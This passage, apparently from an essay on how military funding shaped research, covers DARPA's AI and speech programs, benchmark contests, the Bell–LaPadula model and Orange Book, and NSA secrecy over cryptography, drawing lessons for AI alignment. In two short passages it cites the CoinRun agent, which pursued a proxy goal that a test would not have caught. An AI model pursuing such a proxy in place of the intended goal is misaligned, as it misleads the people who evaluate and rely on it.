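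Some of the changes were in paperwork. Feigenbaum recalled that researchers tried to write military justifications for their projects, although they knew almost nothing about the military. DARPA's staff found these ridiculous and wrote their own, which went to the agency's front office but did not appear in Stanford's copies of the proposals. The only people at Stanford who read them were students who later requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Some oceanographers, by contrast, made the military case for their own projects and boasted of painting them blue for the Navy.

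Lawrence Roberts, who took over the computing office in 1969, gave AI its own line in the budget, which exposed it to questions from the Pentagon and Congress. The National Research Council finds that funding for MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford hardly fell, but that managers now wanted interim reports and tangible results. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill wrote a very skeptical survey of AI for Britain's research council, and a Pentagon panel raised some of the same doubts. DARPA, where George Heilmeier soon became director, then moved money out of robotics. This hurt the Stanford Research Institute, whose robot Shakey had led to lasting advances in planning and machine vision.

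Many pressures acted at once, so nobody can say how much of the shift the amendment caused. Feigenbaum's story suggests that program managers who believed in open-ended research could satisfy the rule on paper. The rule would have mattered more under managers who didn't believe in such research, because it gave them a reason to reject it.

### Speech Understanding Research

In 1971, Roberts started the Speech Understanding Research program against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. Its goal was to build a system that could understand continuous speech, which is much harder than recognizing single words because speakers leave no gaps between words and pronounce each sound differently depending on its neighbors. Roberts wanted the system to handle a vocabulary of 10,000 words, spoken by anyone. An advisory board that included Licklider recommended 1,000 words on a restricted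 subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. DARPA accepted the smaller goal and committed $3 million a year for five years, with a second five years to follow.

Carnegie Mellon's system Harpy came closest to the target. Each sentence allowed by Harpy's simple grammar was stored as a path through one large network of sounds, and the system searched for the path that best matched the recording. Its vocabulary was 1,011 words. Dennis Klatt, a speech scientist who reviewed the project in 1977, reported that Harpy misinterpreted about 5 percent of the test sentences, within the 10 percent that the program allowed.

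DARPA nevertheless ended the program in 1976 and never paid for the second five years. Its managers and the researchers had not fully specified the test at the start, so they could disagree about whether Harpy had passed. Harpy's grammar, for example, made the task much easier by allowing only a few words to come next at any point in a sentence. The National Research Council reports that some researchers, including DARPA's research managers, thought the program had failed.

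Industry continued the work. James and Janet Baker, who had developed a statistical speech recognizer called Dragon at Carnegie Mellon during the program, went to IBM and in 1982 founded Dragon Systems. In 1997 the company released the leading dictation software of its day, which grew directly out of their work at Carnegie Mellon. DARPA had stopped funding a line of research that turned out to work, although it gave Dragon Systems contracts from 1986.

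### Strategic Computing

In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing program, with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years. One motive was Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build supercomputers for AI. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes a disagreement at the top of DARPA about how to present the program. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, thought it was foolish to promise particular uses for technology that did not exist yet. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, knew that Washington would want to hear about particular uses, and got the money by naming three.

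*Computer technology*, a review of the program's history in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that the program had one planned application for each service. The Air Force would get a pilot's associate to advise pilots in flight, the Army a vehicle that drove itself, and the Navy battle management software to help commanders run operations. About 60 percent of the money went to industry. Of the 30 main contractors working on software or AI, more than 20 were established defense companies.

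The National Research Council reproduces figures for all federal spending on AI research in the program's early years, in millions of dollars:

| | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research, all agencies | 44.1 | 86 |
| DARPA's part of the basic research | 21.6 | 36 |
| Applied research, all agencies | 61.5 | 188 |
| Total | 105.6 | 274 |
| Basic research as a share of the total | 42% | 31% |

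Funding for basic research nearly doubled in four years, but its share of the total fell by a quarter. The labels "basic" and "applied" are somewhat arbitrary, because DARPA budgeted all of Strategic Computing as applied research even though its goals required fundamental advances.

The three applications did not perform as promised. Engineers at Martin Marietta, the land vehicle's main contractor, reported public demonstrations in which it followed a paved road for up to 4.5 kilometers at up to 10 kilometers an hour. This was impressive for the time but far short of what a battlefield would require. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, the standard history of the program, call the pressure to have something ready to show "the tyranny of the demonstration". Contractors struggled to meet the major projects' milestones, either because the AI did not work well enough or because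 they could not fit it into larger systems. Expert systems proved brittle, and a market for expensive computers built to run AI programs collapsed when cheaper workstations caught up. The review *ARPA and SCI* suggests that many of the program's goals were premature, in which case better management would not have been enough to meet them.

The cuts fell first on basic research. DARPA's basic AI budget dropped from $44 million in 1987 to $36 million in 1988, while its applied budget continued to grow. Jack Schwartz, who ran the computing office from November 1987 and doubted that AI was ready for a large push, cut AI projects further. The program then gradually became part of a government-wide effort on high-performance computing, with goals such as weather modeling. Between 1991 and 1996, the DARPA budget that included its remaining basic AI research fell from $35 million to $22 million a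 year. Seven people, one of them an acting director, led DARPA during the program's ten years, so laboratories repeatedly had to adapt to a new director's priorities.

DARPA itself commissioned Roland and Shiman's history, and the two historians spent months negotiating over who would control its findings. A later contract required approval before they could publish. A new head of the computing office decided that sponsorship could only do harm, since a favorable book would look like a whitewash and a critical one would help the agency's enemies. DARPA withdrew its money, and Duke University helped cover the shortfall. Roland and Shiman never got full access to the records, but they saw no sign of a cover-up.

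### The common task method

Speech recognition returned to DARPA's budget in 1984 as part of Strategic Computing, but it still had a bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, a senior executive at Bell Laboratories, had compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. In 1985 the program manager Allen Sears, with only a small budget, proposed a way to show exactly what the money was buying. Charles Wayne, a colleague who had come from the National Security Agency, put it into practice two years later. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, think nobody could have got any other kind of speech program funded in America at the time.

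Researchers came to call DARPA's approach the common task method, or benchmarking. DARPA first chose a task, such as transcribing speech, and gave every team the same recordings with correct transcripts. The teams used this data to build and adjust their systems.

Everyone also agreed on the score in advance. For speech this became the word error rate, which compares a system's transcript with the correct one:

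word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the system replaced with wrong ones, D is the number it left out, I is the number it added, and N is the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose a speaker says "show me all the ships in the Pacific" and the system writes "show me the ships in a Pacific now". It left out "all", replaced the second "the" with "a" and added "now". That makes three errors in eight words, or 37.5 percent. Every word counts equally, so leaving out "not" raises the score by the same amount as leaving out "the".

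The teams then ran their finished systems on a test set of recordings that had been withheld from them. Testing on new recordings exposes memorization, since a system can do well on familiar recordings by memorizing their peculiarities. The National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency that later became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), helped DARPA run the tests.

Finally, DARPA repeated the competition every year. The winners could expect funding, but every team had to explain its methods, so before the next round the others could copy whatever had worked. Mark Liberman, a linguist who had worked at Bell Laboratories, remembers a colleague complaining that it was like being back in first grade. According to Liberman, researchers who had objected to formal tests twice a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

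In the first contest, in 1987, a Carnegie Mellon system with hand-written rules competed against a hidden Markov model from the company BBN. A hidden Markov model treats speech as a chain of sounds that the computer cannot observe directly. It learns from many examples how likely each sound is to follow another and how each tends to appear in a recording, then picks the words that make the recording most probable. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering" because they contained almost no theory of language. BBN's model won narrowly. The next year DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical approach won decisively.

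Error rates fell greatly over the following decades. IBM reported that on recorded telephone conversations, which are much harder than the early tasks, its systems got about 43 percent of words wrong in 1995, 15 percent in 2004, 8 percent in 2015 and 5.5 percent in 2017. Professional transcribers get roughly 5 or 6 percent wrong. The figures are not strictly comparable because the test recordings changed. The later gains also owed much to neural networks and company funding.

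*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits DARPA's authority and resources with making the method the norm in AI and helping to move the field from hand-written rules to machine learning. DARPA's contests probably sped up that change, but they were not its only cause. Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s, and IBM had continued to work on statistical recognition after DARPA stopped funding speech recognition in 1976. Until the 1980s, computers were too slow and digital recordings too scarce to train large statistical models. As computers became fast enough, the contests gave researchers results that were hard to dispute.

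### What researchers gained and lost

Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 natural language processing researchers for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*. The older ones remembered a time of "patient money" from DARPA, with no deliverables, when everyone knew everyone else and a good demonstration made people gasp because no machine had done it before. Benchmarks became dominant in their part of the field in the late 1990s and early 2000s, about a decade after the first speech contest. One interviewee connected the change to Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, and summed up his attitude as "show me the metrics".

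The interviewees disagreed sharply about whether this was an improvement. Some said that comparing results on the same data had brought people together and moved the field on from elegant techniques that did not work. Others regretted that the field had become less willing to take risks. They pointed out that ideas could not get funding unless they scored well immediately, and blamed this for the neglect of neural networks until about 2011. If they are right, the scoring system held back the method that later scored highest. Koch and Peterson offer another explanation, that neural networks were slow and difficult to train before researchers ran them on graphics chips.

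Twenty years later, nearly all the people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed found benchmarks insufficient, though many still thought them necessary. One said the immediate goal of a typical paper had to be "another 2%". The interviewees had all published at least three papers in the field, and most worked in North America. People who had left the field or never got into it might be harsher. One interviewee mentioned colleagues in linguistics who had left because the focus on machine learning alienated them.

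Outsiders did gain something from the speech evaluations, where anyone with a good enough system could do well. Under Licklider, a researcher had needed the right teacher. The National Research Council notes that AT&T, Cambridge University and a French laboratory took part alongside DARPA's contractors. It also warns that the range of approaches may have narrowed because every group quickly adopted the winning techniques.

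The strongest evidence of narrowing comes from Koch and Peterson's count of papers published between 1993 and 2018. In 2012 a neural network won a major image recognition contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points below its rivals'. From 2013, papers on neural networks multiplied, while research on the other main approaches stayed roughly level. Koch and Peterson describe those approaches as fading away, but in their data only the approaches' share of papers collapsed.

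DARPA's method cannot by itself explain why the field converged on one technique. For more than 20 years after the first contest, researchers competed on benchmarks with decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and other very different techniques, each popular for a time. The field converged only when one technique improved reliably with more data and computing power, and by then technology companies were replacing the government as the main outside influence. A common score gave everyone a reason to adopt that technique at the same time.

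### How a score redirects a field

Benchmark scores made it harder for linguists to justify studying grammar and for machine learning researchers to justify caring whether people could understand their models, though nobody at DARPA forbade either. As benchmarks spread, conferences came to expect a record result before accepting a paper, and the safest way to get one was to make a slight improvement to the current best system. Koch and Peterson found that tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced learning curves, which plot a system's accuracy against the number of examples it learned from. Researchers whose system learns from very little data therefore no longer have an obvious place to show it.

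A single score can also mislead. Sparck Jones (2001), in *Automatic language and information processing*, acknowledged that DARPA's evaluations had raised standards but pointed out that they relied on very strong assumptions. *Position* (2026) argues that machine learning should value ideas above leaderboard gains, and cites evidence that a method's rank can depend more on the choice of test set than on the method. Chance variation between training runs can be larger than the improvement a paper reports.

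DARPA's method works when what a funder wants is nearly the same as what it can score, as with transcribing speech. Alignment researchers have a particular reason to worry that the two may differ. The CoinRun agent would also have passed a withheld test if the new levels had come from the same source as the training levels, with the coin always at the far right.

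## Computer security defined by the military's need for secrecy

DARPA chose how to measure success in speech recognition, but nobody disputed what the task meant. There was no agreed definition of a "secure" computer when the US military began paying for computer security research around 1970. The research first needed one, and it came from the rules for handling classified documents.

### Classified files on shared computers

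Early computers usually ran one user's program after another. In the 1960s ARPA paid for much of the early work on time-sharing, which let many people use one machine at once, with their programs and data side by side in its memory. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997), a history that draws on interviews with participants, describes universities as relaxed about keeping users' work separate. A time-sharing system had to stop one program from overwriting another's memory, but nobody at MIT worried much about users reading each other's data.

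In 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks other countries' codes and protects US government communications, told a computing conference that the armed forces needed more protection than commercial computers offered. Designers had to assume that users' programs were hostile. Products on the market could stop a program from writing in the wrong part of memory but not from reading there, and Peters thought that preventing such reading was just as important for classified material. The military was therefore adding a demand for secrecy to the protection against wrongful changes that manufacturers had begun to provide.

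The Air Force's airlift command mostly carried unclassified cargo but sometimes flew secret missions with the same aircraft. It wanted one computer that could handle both and that people without clearance could also use. In 1972 an Air Force panel estimated that the lack of such computers was costing the service $100 million a year, and proposed an $8 million research program. Teams of testers had succeeded every time they tried to break into existing systems, even after expensive repairs.

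Roger Schell, the Air Force major who had commissioned the study, thought more testing would not help, since a system that survived an attack might have faced only unimaginative attackers. He wanted designers to put all security functions into a small core of software, the security kernel, which would check every request for data. They could then compare the kernel with a mathematical definition of security.

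### The Bell–LaPadula model

Between 1972 and 1976, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE, a nonprofit that advised the Air Force, wrote the definition of computer security that prevailed. They had to decide for themselves what security meant. According to CERIAS, a security research center at Purdue University that summarized a later talk by Bell, their assignment was to produce a mathematical model of computer security, with no other details.

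In their model, every user, program and file has a label with two parts. L is a level, from Unclassified through Confidential and Secret to Top Secret. C is a set of subject categories, such as submarines. One label is at least as high as another if its level is at least as high and it includes all of the other's categories:

(L₁, C₁) ≥ (L₂, C₂) if and only if L₁ ≥ L₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂

The two main rules then govern what a subject s (a user, or a program running for one) may do with an object o, such as a file:

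- No reading up: s may read o only if label(s) ≥ label(o).
- No writing down: s may write to o only if label(o) ≥ label(s).

The table adapts an example from a lecture by Bellovin (2005). Pat has clearance for Secret files on submarines, and Chris for Top Secret files on aircraft. Neither label is higher than the other.

| File | Label | Pat may | Chris may |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canteen menu | Unclassified | read | read |
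| Torpedo | Secret, submarines | read and write | do neither |
| Sonar | Top Secret, submarines | write | do neither |
| Runway | Top Secret, aircraft | do neither | read and write |

The first rule is the usual rule for paper documents. The second looks odd because it stops Pat from correcting the canteen menu. Bell and LaPadula added it because of the Trojan horse, a program that does something useful while secretly doing something else. Pat might run a text editor that secretly copies the torpedo file into the menu, where anyone could read it. The second rule blocks this copying, whatever the editor's author intended. If a program s reads file a and writes to file b, then label(b) ≥ label(s) ≥ label(a), so information can only move between equal labels or upward.

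Bell and LaPadula also proved that if a system starts in a secure state and every change follows the rules, it stays secure. An evaluator would only have to check that the kernel obeyed the model, rather than imagine every possible attack.

The table also shows that the two rules do little to prevent wrongful changes. Pat may write to the sonar file without being able to read it. That leaks nothing, but Pat could fill the file with nonsense.

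Researchers put a great deal of work into covert channels, which are leaks that the rules missed. Suppose a computer refuses to let anyone change a file while someone else is reading it. A Top Secret program can then send a message by opening and closing an unclassified file while an uncleared program keeps trying to write to it. Each refused write means 1 and each successful write means 0. Designers found that they could slow such channels but could not remove them all without making the computer much worse for legitimate users.

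### The Orange Book

By 1980 the Pentagon wanted manufacturers to build secure computers as ordinary commercial products and a government center to rate them. Stephen Walker, the official behind the plan, proposed housing the center at the civilian National Bureau of Standards. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, pounded the desk and said, "I will never let that happen." The center opened inside the NSA in 1981.

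Its criteria appeared in August 1983, and researchers called them the Orange Book after the color of the cover. The revised edition, which the Department of Defense (1985) issued as *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, has seven classes in four divisions:

| Class | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| D | None; for systems that failed to reach a higher class |
| C1, C2 | Users control who may see their files; C2 also records what each user does |
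| B1, B2, B3 | Labels and compulsory rules like Bell and LaPadula's, with increasingly strict demands on the design |
| A1 | The same functions as B3, with formal proof about the design |

The Orange Book's general definition of security covers reading, writing and deleting information. But the book's stated purpose places "particular emphasis on preventing the disclosure of data", and the mandatory rules in its higher security classes focus on secrecy. It also invites people outside national security to consider whether the criteria apply to all sensitive data, including financial and medical records.

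A1 required proof because nobody can test a complex system in every possible state, and an attacker needs only one state that the testers missed. Developers had to write the design in a formal language and show that it was consistent with a mathematical model of the security policy, using an approved verification tool where possible. They could use informal arguments to show that the finished program matched the design. Early drafts included a higher class, A2, which required proof down to the source code, but the final version left this for the future.

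### What happened to program verification

Program verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. Before the military took an interest, computer scientists were already working on it, partly because so much software in the 1960s had been late and faulty. In the United States, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger, security then became the leading early use of the technique. Agencies concerned with security paid for much of the work at SRI, a research institute in California, where Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore's theorem prover became the key tool for automating proofs.

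The work was slower than its sponsors had hoped. SRI began designing a "provably secure operating system" (PSOS) in 1973. Seven years later, after writing a 400-page specification, its researchers suggested that the P might stand for "potentially". A group at the University of California, Los Angeles, verified 35 to 40 percent of a kernel and never finished. On one successful project using Gypsy, a verification system from the University of Texas, highly trained specialists verified two to six lines of code a day. At that rate, one specialist would take between 33 and 100 years to verify a kernel of 50,000 lines, about the size of one that the Digital Equipment Corporation later built. There were probably fewer than 200 such specialists.

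This is why the Orange Book settled for proof of the design. Boyer and Moore called that a "travesty of mathematical proof", because verifying a design guarantees nothing about the program, which different people may have written separately. Peter Neumann of SRI disagreed, arguing that by the time anyone could prove a whole system correct, manufacturers would be several versions ahead. He thought the biggest benefit came from finding flaws in the design, since proofs about the code were worthless if the specification was wrong.

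A specification can also be wrong because it defines security badly. In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described an imaginary System Z, which answers any request by lowering every label to the bottom level. Everyone can then read everything without breaking either rule, and McLean claimed that the system would still count as secure under Bell and LaPadula's theorem. Bell replied to criticism of the model in *Concerning “Modeling” of Computer Security* (1988). He said that the model was an abstraction for thinking about a problem, as models are in physics, and that the critic had confused this with a logician's idea of a model. Whoever was right, the theorem could not show whether its own definition of security was adequate.

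Official approval also created problems for the verification researchers. After the center endorsed three sets of tools, their developers had to convert them to run on its Multics computer, just as other users were moving to smaller machines. Endorsement also made the tools subject to export controls. Walker, who had made verification a funding priority, complained that the NSA was killing technologies it should have promoted.

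The military gave verification researchers money, difficult problems and a reason to automate proofs. It also tied much of the early American work to one kind of property, secrecy. By the mid-1990s, proofs of secure designs were no more common than they had been ten years earlier. Safety-critical systems such as aircraft controls were becoming the leading application, and Europeans were playing a larger part. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* describes a later revival after decades "in the shadows".

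### Clark and Wilson's objection

In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney published a comparison of military and commercial security policies. They argued that businesses mainly need to prevent fraud and error, and so worry most about wrongful changes to their data. Computer scientists call protection from such changes "integrity" and call protection from disclosure "confidentiality".

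Suppose a company labels its payroll file Confidential and gives Lee, a payroll clerk, a Confidential clearance. Lee raises their own salary from $4,000 to $5,000 a month, then adds an invented employee whose $3,000 monthly salary goes to a cousin's bank account. Lee's label equals the file's, so Lee may both read it and write to it. Nobody without clearance has learned anything. A computer with a perfectly verified Bell–LaPadula kernel would allow all of this, and the company would lose $48,000 a year. Taking away Lee's permission to change the file would not solve this, because changing it is Lee's job.

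Clark and Wilson's remedy came from accounting. Users would change important data only through approved programs that kept the records consistent, much as double-entry bookkeeping requires matching entries in two accounts. The system would store which users could run which programs on which data, rather than which users could read or write which files. It would also divide sensitive tasks between people. In a payroll system, one user could run the program that enters hours worked, but only a manager could run the one that approves a new employee. A third program would compare the payroll with the personnel department's own list. Two dishonest people could still work together to evade these controls, and someone would have to certify that the programs were correct.

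The objection quickly drew attention, even at the NSA, whose computer security center co-sponsored a workshop that October. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, the workshop was a response to Clark and Wilson's paper. In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, Brewer and Nash then formalized another commercial rule, under which an analyst who has seen one company's secrets may not look at a competitor's. They described such commercial policies as "quite alien" to military thinking.

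The military had not forbidden research on integrity. MITRE's researchers had modeled it in the early 1970s, and SRI's operating system design included it, but it never became as prominent as confidentiality. Businesses were not offering to pay for an alternative either. In a 1981 survey of formal security models, Landwehr explained that they all concerned military security because the need had so far been more apparent there. Without military money, computer scientists might have developed fewer formal models of any kind, rather than developing one like Clark and Wilson's sooner.

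### Few buyers for the top rating

Steven Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) tabulates the evaluations completed between 1984 and 1998. Counting repeat evaluations of the same product, only 4 of the 76 reached A1, while 60 were in C2 or B1. Lipner had worked on the Air Force's security research at MITRE, reviewed the Orange Book before publication, and later managed Digital's attempt at an A1 system.

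Digital conceived its kernel in 1981 and began full testing with outside customers in late 1989. By then the computer it ran on was slow and expensive compared with newer models, and many users had moved from shared machines to workstations. The kernel did not support Ethernet, a standard way of connecting computers. Export controls would probably have interfered with sales even to close allies. Lipner canceled the product in 1990 because the market was too small.

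Honeywell's SCOMP was the first system to get an A1 rating, but the company sold fewer than 30 of the original version. When Honeywell planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that A1 would add at most 5 percent to the market for a B3 system, so the company dropped the formal proofs. Government buyers often asked for strong security, then waived the requirement when they saw a cheaper, more modern product without it. Low sales kept prices high, which reduced sales further.

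Lipner reports that commercial customers did not need the compulsory labels and would not use them. The labels did not suit all military work either. In an experiment with military messages, a system based on Bell–LaPadula proved almost unusable. From the late 1980s the NSA's center concentrated on getting agencies to buy C2 systems, and an international scheme replaced the Orange Book around the end of the 1990s. Lipner concludes that the Orange Book diverted much of the research community's effort into "blind alleys", including formal models of compulsory security. The C2 features, such as individual logins and records of users' actions, are now common, though manufacturers might have added them anyway.

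The military's definition therefore lasted longest where the military paid for research or issued the ratings. It influenced customers much less, since they knew what they wanted to protect and could buy something else.

### What "aligned" could come to mean

The Department of Defense acknowledged in the Orange Book that a system is secure only with respect to a specific policy. Calling an AI system "aligned" is similarly incomplete until someone specifies whom it should be faithful to. Lee's computer did exactly what an authorized user wanted, at the expense of the employer. DARPA uses "control" to mean reliably carrying out human intent, which leaves open whose intent counts when people disagree. A military customer might reasonably want a system that follows its commanders' orders, and researchers could satisfy that definition without studying how the system should treat anyone else.

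The definition also has to specify which failures matter. A military funder would most obviously worry about an enemy tampering with the system, but a rating based only on resistance to attack would miss a mistake like the CoinRun agent's. A system might also resist attack and pursue the intended goal, but still help an authorized operator do something wrong.

Banks could reject the Orange Book's definition of security because they bought their own computers. Civilians affected by a military AI system do not choose or buy it, so they would have no comparable way to reject a definition of alignment that left them out.

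## Cryptography and the fight over secret research

The National Security Agency influenced computer security research mainly through the systems it agreed to rate. In cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, it wanted to keep some results from being published. The effects of such secrecy are hard to measure because outsiders don't know what was withheld. But in two cases from the 1970s, people working in secret made discoveries that outsiders later made independently and published, so we can compare the dates.

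### Public-key cryptography

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages traditionally had to share a secret key first, by courier or some other safe route. James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, looked for a way to avoid this. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Schneier traces Ellis's work to an older scheme in which the receiver alone hid the message, so the sender needed no key. The US government had classified that scheme too.

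In January 1970 Ellis showed in a classified paper that people could send secure messages without a shared key, but his method used tables far too large to be practical. In November 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method, essentially the one now called RSA. In 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could listen to.

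In RSA, the receiver multiplies two prime numbers, say 3 and 11, and publishes the product, 33, along with an exponent, 7. To send the number 4, the sender calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 16. The receiver has a second, secret exponent, 3, and uses it to calculate 16³ = 4,096. Dividing that by 33 leaves the original message, 4. An eavesdropper needs the two primes to work out the secret exponent. Anyone can split 33 into its primes, but splitting the product of two primes that are each a hundred digits long was far beyond any method that mathematicians had published in the 1970s.

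Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced RSA in 1977. Britain's GCHQ began to release papers on its own work in December 1997. Diffie accepted the agency's claim to parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. The Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* says Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of the British work, and credits Diffie with creating a new field of research.

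At GCHQ, nearly four years passed between Ellis's proof that public-key encryption was possible and Cocks's practical method. In open research, the step from Diffie and Hellman's proposal to RSA took about a year. The difference in this one comparison could be luck, but many more mathematicians could work on the problem once it was published.

### Differential cryptanalysis

The other discovery was a way of breaking codes. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. IBM designed a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. Each round mixes in part of a secret key and passes the result through eight lookup tables.

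An attacker without the key cannot follow one message through the rounds, but can follow the difference between two messages. DES mixes in the key with an operation written ⊕, which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If a and b are the same part of the two messages and k is the key, then:

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The key has canceled out. The tables then change the difference unevenly. For one input difference, 32 pairs of inputs could produce any of 16 output differences, so an even spread would give each output difference two pairs. In one DES table, a single output difference occurs for eight of the 32 pairs. The attacker can work out the key by having huge numbers of message pairs encrypted and looking for the most likely patterns, a method called differential cryptanalysis.

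Biham and Shamir (1990), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, used differential cryptanalysis to break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. The full 16-round version was much harder to break. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explained that the IBM team had known about the attack by 1974 and had chosen the tables in DES to resist it. To break all 16 rounds, an attacker would have to get the key's owner to encrypt about 160 trillion messages. After discussions with the NSA, IBM had kept its reasons for choosing those tables private, because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other codes.

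| Idea | Found in secret | Published by outsiders | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that public-key cryptography is possible | January 1970 | 1976 | about 6 years |
| RSA | November 1973 | 1977 | about 4 years |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | 1974 | 1976 | about 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | by 1974 | 1990 | about 16 years |

These delays show how long outsiders went without an idea, but not what they would have done with it. They also exclude any secret that nobody has rediscovered. Economists have since measured the effects of a larger group of secrecy orders.

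The 16-year delay did some visible harm. Designers who had never heard of the attack kept proposing codes that were vulnerable to it. One was FEAL, from the Japanese company NTT. In 1988 Bert den Boer broke a version of it by comparing the encryptions of related messages. IBM's silence also made people distrust DES. Many suspected that the unexplained tables hid a weakness, although according to Coppersmith, IBM had been hiding a strength. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* followed an investigation into whether the NSA had interfered improperly.

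### Warnings, secrecy orders and grants

American academics began publishing on cryptography in the mid-1970s, and the government had no settled way to respond. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that in 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, was planning a symposium with several papers on new codes. A member named Joseph Meyer wrote to warn that presenting them might break the law on arms exports. Meyer gave only a home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The work he warned about included research by Hellman's group at Stanford, according to *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Academies, 1996).

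The society went ahead. Some professors presented their graduate students' papers so that the universities would back them legally, and the government took no action. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress scholarship and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device that George Davida, a computer scientist there, had invented. Six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida to keep the invention secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order gave no reason or end date and mentioned no right of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. After protests and wide press coverage, the government lifted the order on Davida's device in June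 1978 and the one on the scrambler that October.

The NSA also took an interest in research grants. In 1975 a researcher asked the National Science Foundation (NSF) whether only the NSA could legally fund cryptography, and the foundation's lawyers found no basis for that restriction. In 1977 an NSF official agreed to send the NSA proposals for review but refused to accept a negative review without reasons. In the summer of 1980, Inman wrote to the foundation about proposals from Adleman and Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA. The NSA believed that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that they ask it for funding instead.

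The foundation paid for both projects. Adleman's grant, approved that December, allowed the foundation to take up to 60 days before publication to review anything he found that might need classifying. MIT, where Rivest worked, objected that this condition conflicted with its policy and was unnecessary, since it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. Rivest's grant came through in September 1981, more than a year after Inman's letter, with wording that both sides accepted.

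### Inman's case for restraint

The NSA had good reasons to worry about published research. Foreign governments could learn from it to use codes that the agency could not break, or discover that their existing codes were weak and replace them. They might also find ways to break American codes. In 1982 the United States was still using some encryption machines from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing others to serve through 2030. Engineers extended the life of old machines by modifying them a little at a time, so a paper about a new design could expose many older ones.

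Academics did not know which codes were in use, so they could not judge these risks themselves, and the agency could not undo a publication. Asking researchers to show it their papers first was a modest request compared with a secrecy order. Differential cryptanalysis was a good example of what the agency feared, because one paper on it could weaken many codes at once.

Critics could point out that businesses also needed strong codes. Wallerstein lists this among the government's own concerns, since foreign agents could do great economic damage by tampering with commercial data, and too much secrecy would leave companies unprotected. The case for restraint was therefore stronger for methods of breaking codes than for methods of protecting data, such as RSA. RSA had also been public for three years when Inman wrote to the foundation. Researchers had to take the most important part of the argument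 on trust, because the NSA could not show them the codes at risk.

### The Public Cryptography Study Group

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. The NSF paid for it. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. None of them had sought security clearance for the task. They considered making researchers submit their papers to the NSA and decided against it, partly because they could not tell how much secrecy was necessary.

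In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial in which authors would send papers to the NSA when they sent them to a journal. The agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. If an author disagreed, a committee of five could review the case, but the author could still publish regardless of the outcome. The NSA's director would choose two of the committee's members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three.

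Davida, a member of the group, voted against the plan. Davida argued that basic research was hard to tell apart from knowledge about working systems, and that a voluntary system could be the first step toward a compulsory one.

By the time of Wallerstein's account, the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, raised concerns about two, and reached an agreement with the authors in both cases. That suggests that few papers were dangerous, or that authors with dangerous ones did not submit them. The agency still feared that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through, especially as more companies took an interest in the field, and it disliked reviewing papers that journals already had.

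### Directive 189

While cryptographers were testing the voluntary review, officials worried more broadly that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology from universities. The Defense Department and the NSF sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study, which concluded in 1982 that open university research contributed little to the problem. It also warned that "security through secrecy" would eventually weaken American technology.

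President Reagan responded in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189, the origin of the Pentagon's later rules on fundamental research. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) states that the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, agencies must use classification rather than ask researchers to withhold unclassified results. They must decide whether classification is needed before they award the money.

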